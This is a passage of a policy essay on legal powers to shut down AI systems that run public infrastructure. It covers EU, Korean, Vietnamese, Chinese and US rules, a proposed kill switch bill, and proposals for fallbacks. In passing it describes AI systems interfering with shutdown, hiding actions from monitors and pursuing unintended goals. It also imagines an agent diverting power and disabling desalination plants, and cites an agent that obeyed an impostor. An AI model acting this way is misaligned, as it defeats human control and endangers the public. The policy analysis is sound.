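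Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems a week before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into other products, it is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay was that companies needed technical standards to help them comply. A city could therefore spend another 16 months building its services around a steward before the law requires a stop button.

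### Emergency shutdown in Asia

Since 2020, South Korean law has allowed the head of any central government agency to ask whoever develops, uses or provides an AI service to shut it down if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have "good cause" to refuse.

The Korean law does not list the loss of essential services as a good cause for refusing a shutdown, but a waterworks that would run dry could make a strong case. The law would also be hard to use against a steward whose bias did its damage slowly, since no particular death might ever be imminent. Agencies can ask for a shutdown, but the minister responsible can only recommend that companies build the means to do it. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how emergency shutdown might work, which suggests that nobody had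 settled how to do it when the power was created.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets government agencies require that a system be suspended after a serious incident. Systems already in use have a year to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, the authorities can still suspend a system that risks serious harm. Perez doesn't say why those three sectors get longer, but it may be because changes there would be more disruptive.

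China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services come closest to addressing the possibility that people may depend on a system. Providers must plan for the end of a service and notify users before it ends. A similar rule elsewhere would have given GPT-4o's users some warning before they lost access to the model in August 2025. But notice doesn't give users a replacement, and the rules cover companions and similar products, not AI systems that run infrastructure such as waterworks.

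### Two American bills that mention disruption

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down fully and to state in advance when they would do so. When shutting one down, they would have had to consider the risk of "disruptions to critical infrastructure". The governor vetoed the bill that September.

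That clause recognised the disruption a shutdown would cause but did nothing to reduce it. A developer who weighed the disruption honestly would have had little reason to hesitate while a city's dispatchers could still do the work well, but much more reason once their skills had decayed. Unless someone has a duty to keep the dispatchers in practice, such a clause gives the developer a better legal excuse for not shutting the AI down as the city becomes more dependent on it.

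The *AI Kill Switch Act* would go further. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and Congress had not passed it by early October. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. They would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down completely.

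The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include interference by anyone or anything with a lawful shutdown, a system hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

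These conditions fit a dramatic failure better than a slow one. If the steward did $13 million of unintended harm a year, the most the council in the earlier example would tolerate, the damage would take nearly eight years to reach $100 million. Officials might act sooner if they could show that the steward was pursuing a goal of its own. But if the vendor had deliberately tilted the allocations, the result would be what the developer intended, and the order might have no legal basis.

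When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move an operation to a backup or an earlier version. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), describes the ability to slow a system down as a requirement, but the bill lists it only among the measures to consider. That difference could matter to a city, because slowing a steward down or moving one service to a backup would do much less harm than a full shutdown.

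### No duty to rehearse

Perez reprints the stopping provisions of the seven binding instruments in full. None of them requires anyone to rehearse a stop, keep a fallback or limit how much people rely on the system. They also don't specify what happens to a stopping power that nobody uses for decades.

Some texts come close to these requirements. Another article of the EU's Act allows suppliers to use backup plans to make a high-risk system robust, but doesn't require it. Microsoft's internal standard requires its developers to describe how they would return to an earlier version and how long the change would take to reach every user. This information is useful for planning a shutdown, but the standard has no legal force.

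The American bill would require officials to check, by audit or inspection, that a company had obeyed an order. The check would come only after a real shutdown, too late to discover that the switch didn't work. The bill would also make the Secretary renew the rule on shutdown capability every year. Renewal would remind officials of their power, as the four-week deadline in Scotland reminds ministers of theirs, but it would not give anyone practice in using it.

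Six of the seven instruments let a public authority order some kind of halt, but only the EU's Act requires suppliers to build in a way to stop the system. All seven leave fallback arrangements to other laws, and Perez found none that requires a service to be able to run without AI. A city could therefore comply with every stopping provision in the survey and still be unable to shut down its AI without interrupting the services that depend on it.

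### Securing the power before people depend on AI

Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI system at every point where someone could halt it. In the city, the vendor might control the model, the council the connections to the pumps, and a cloud company the servers. Stopping the model would not recall an instruction the pumps had already received, and the steward might switch to another connection if one were cut. Perez therefore wants all these parties to agree on a binding plan before the system goes into use, and a public agency to be able to give emergency orders to the companies that run the servers and networks.

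Perez also discusses building AI chips that stop working unless a regulator or manufacturer regularly renews their permission to run. This would prevent the simplest form of disuse, since somebody would have to exercise the power at every renewal. But officials could end up renewing automatically, as a council might approve a steward's budget without reading it. If they refused to renew, the city would lose its water just as it would after an ordinary shutdown, and a missed renewal could cause the same loss by accident.

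The minimum-service duty would do more than any other part of the proposal to reduce the disruption from a shutdown. Regulators in each sector would set the minimum, and they would need a plan of their own that didn't rely on the systems they might order stopped. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they could restore them, which would make it harder for a vendor to keep a city as a customer by controlling its data.

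A fallback for the software isn't always enough. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity to itself and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants would stay down for days even after the agent was stopped. In September 2026, a bloom of microbes caused a similar failure, shutting down most of Israel's desalination capacity. A country that depends on desalination needs stored water as well as people who can run the plants.

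In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a broader case for acting early. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and rates how easily they could reverse each one. He rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse and the influence of AI companies as easier, but he thinks each makes the other worse. As people build AI into the economy, the armed forces and their private lives, the immediate losses from restraint become easier to see, even if continuing would be more dangerous.

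These ratings are Barnett's judgement, not measurements. They concern limits on developing new AI, under which a city's steward could keep running. Shutting down the steward would take away a service people already use, so dependence should be a greater obstacle to shutdown than to those limits. But Barnett's main recommendations, such as tracking AI chips and watching what new models can do, would not help the city manage without its steward.

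Barnett's argument about timing applies more directly to the city. He thinks nobody can identify the point of no return beforehand, so governments should act before the evidence is clear. A council that lays off its dispatchers a few at a time has the same problem, because it won't be obvious which layoff leaves the city unable to cope with a shutdown. This is a reason to set a minimum early, though it doesn't show how high the minimum should be.

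### Wrongful stops and benefits forgone

People can also misuse the power to stop an AI, as they do other emergency controls. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Misuse is more dangerous when an AI system obeys too readily. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. If several companies and agencies can stop a steward, an impostor has more people to imitate, so the system needs an identity check that the steward can't alter.

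An official might also use the power for political ends. When the US government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, it published no specific national-security finding. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe systems, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide a legal process, but it would favour the government. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to court, but the bill sets no expiry date for orders.

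Perez proposes that emergency orders state their reasons, expire unless officials show again that they are needed, and specify what must happen before the system can restart. These limits would make it harder to punish a company indefinitely. They could also help a vendor trying to outlast a justified shutdown, because a city may need months to replace a biased steward and would have to justify the order again at every renewal. A longer first period might suit a city with a good fallback, since a mistaken order would do less damage there.

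Giving one official sole power to order a shutdown makes that power easier to abuse, but spreading it widely can mean that nobody uses it. In Korea, any central agency can request an emergency shutdown, so each could reasonably wait for another to act. Voluntary cooperation is also hard to enforce. When the Conficker computer worm spread in 2008, security companies and internet registries worked together to contain it, but a participant recalled that they couldn't force anyone to do anything because members would have quit.

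Even a lawful and well-meant stop can do economic harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the government had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government then issued another order with the same effect. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs and that deepwater permits fell by about 71 per cent, though the spill may account for some of those losses. A government that shut down every city's steward because one had failed could do similar damage, even though many of the others might have been working well.

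To limit dependence, a law could make every city leave a quarter of its allocation work to human dispatchers. This would keep people in practice, but residents would get slightly worse service every year, even if nobody ever ordered a shutdown. The law would need an exception for places like the desert city, where people could never do the work by hand.
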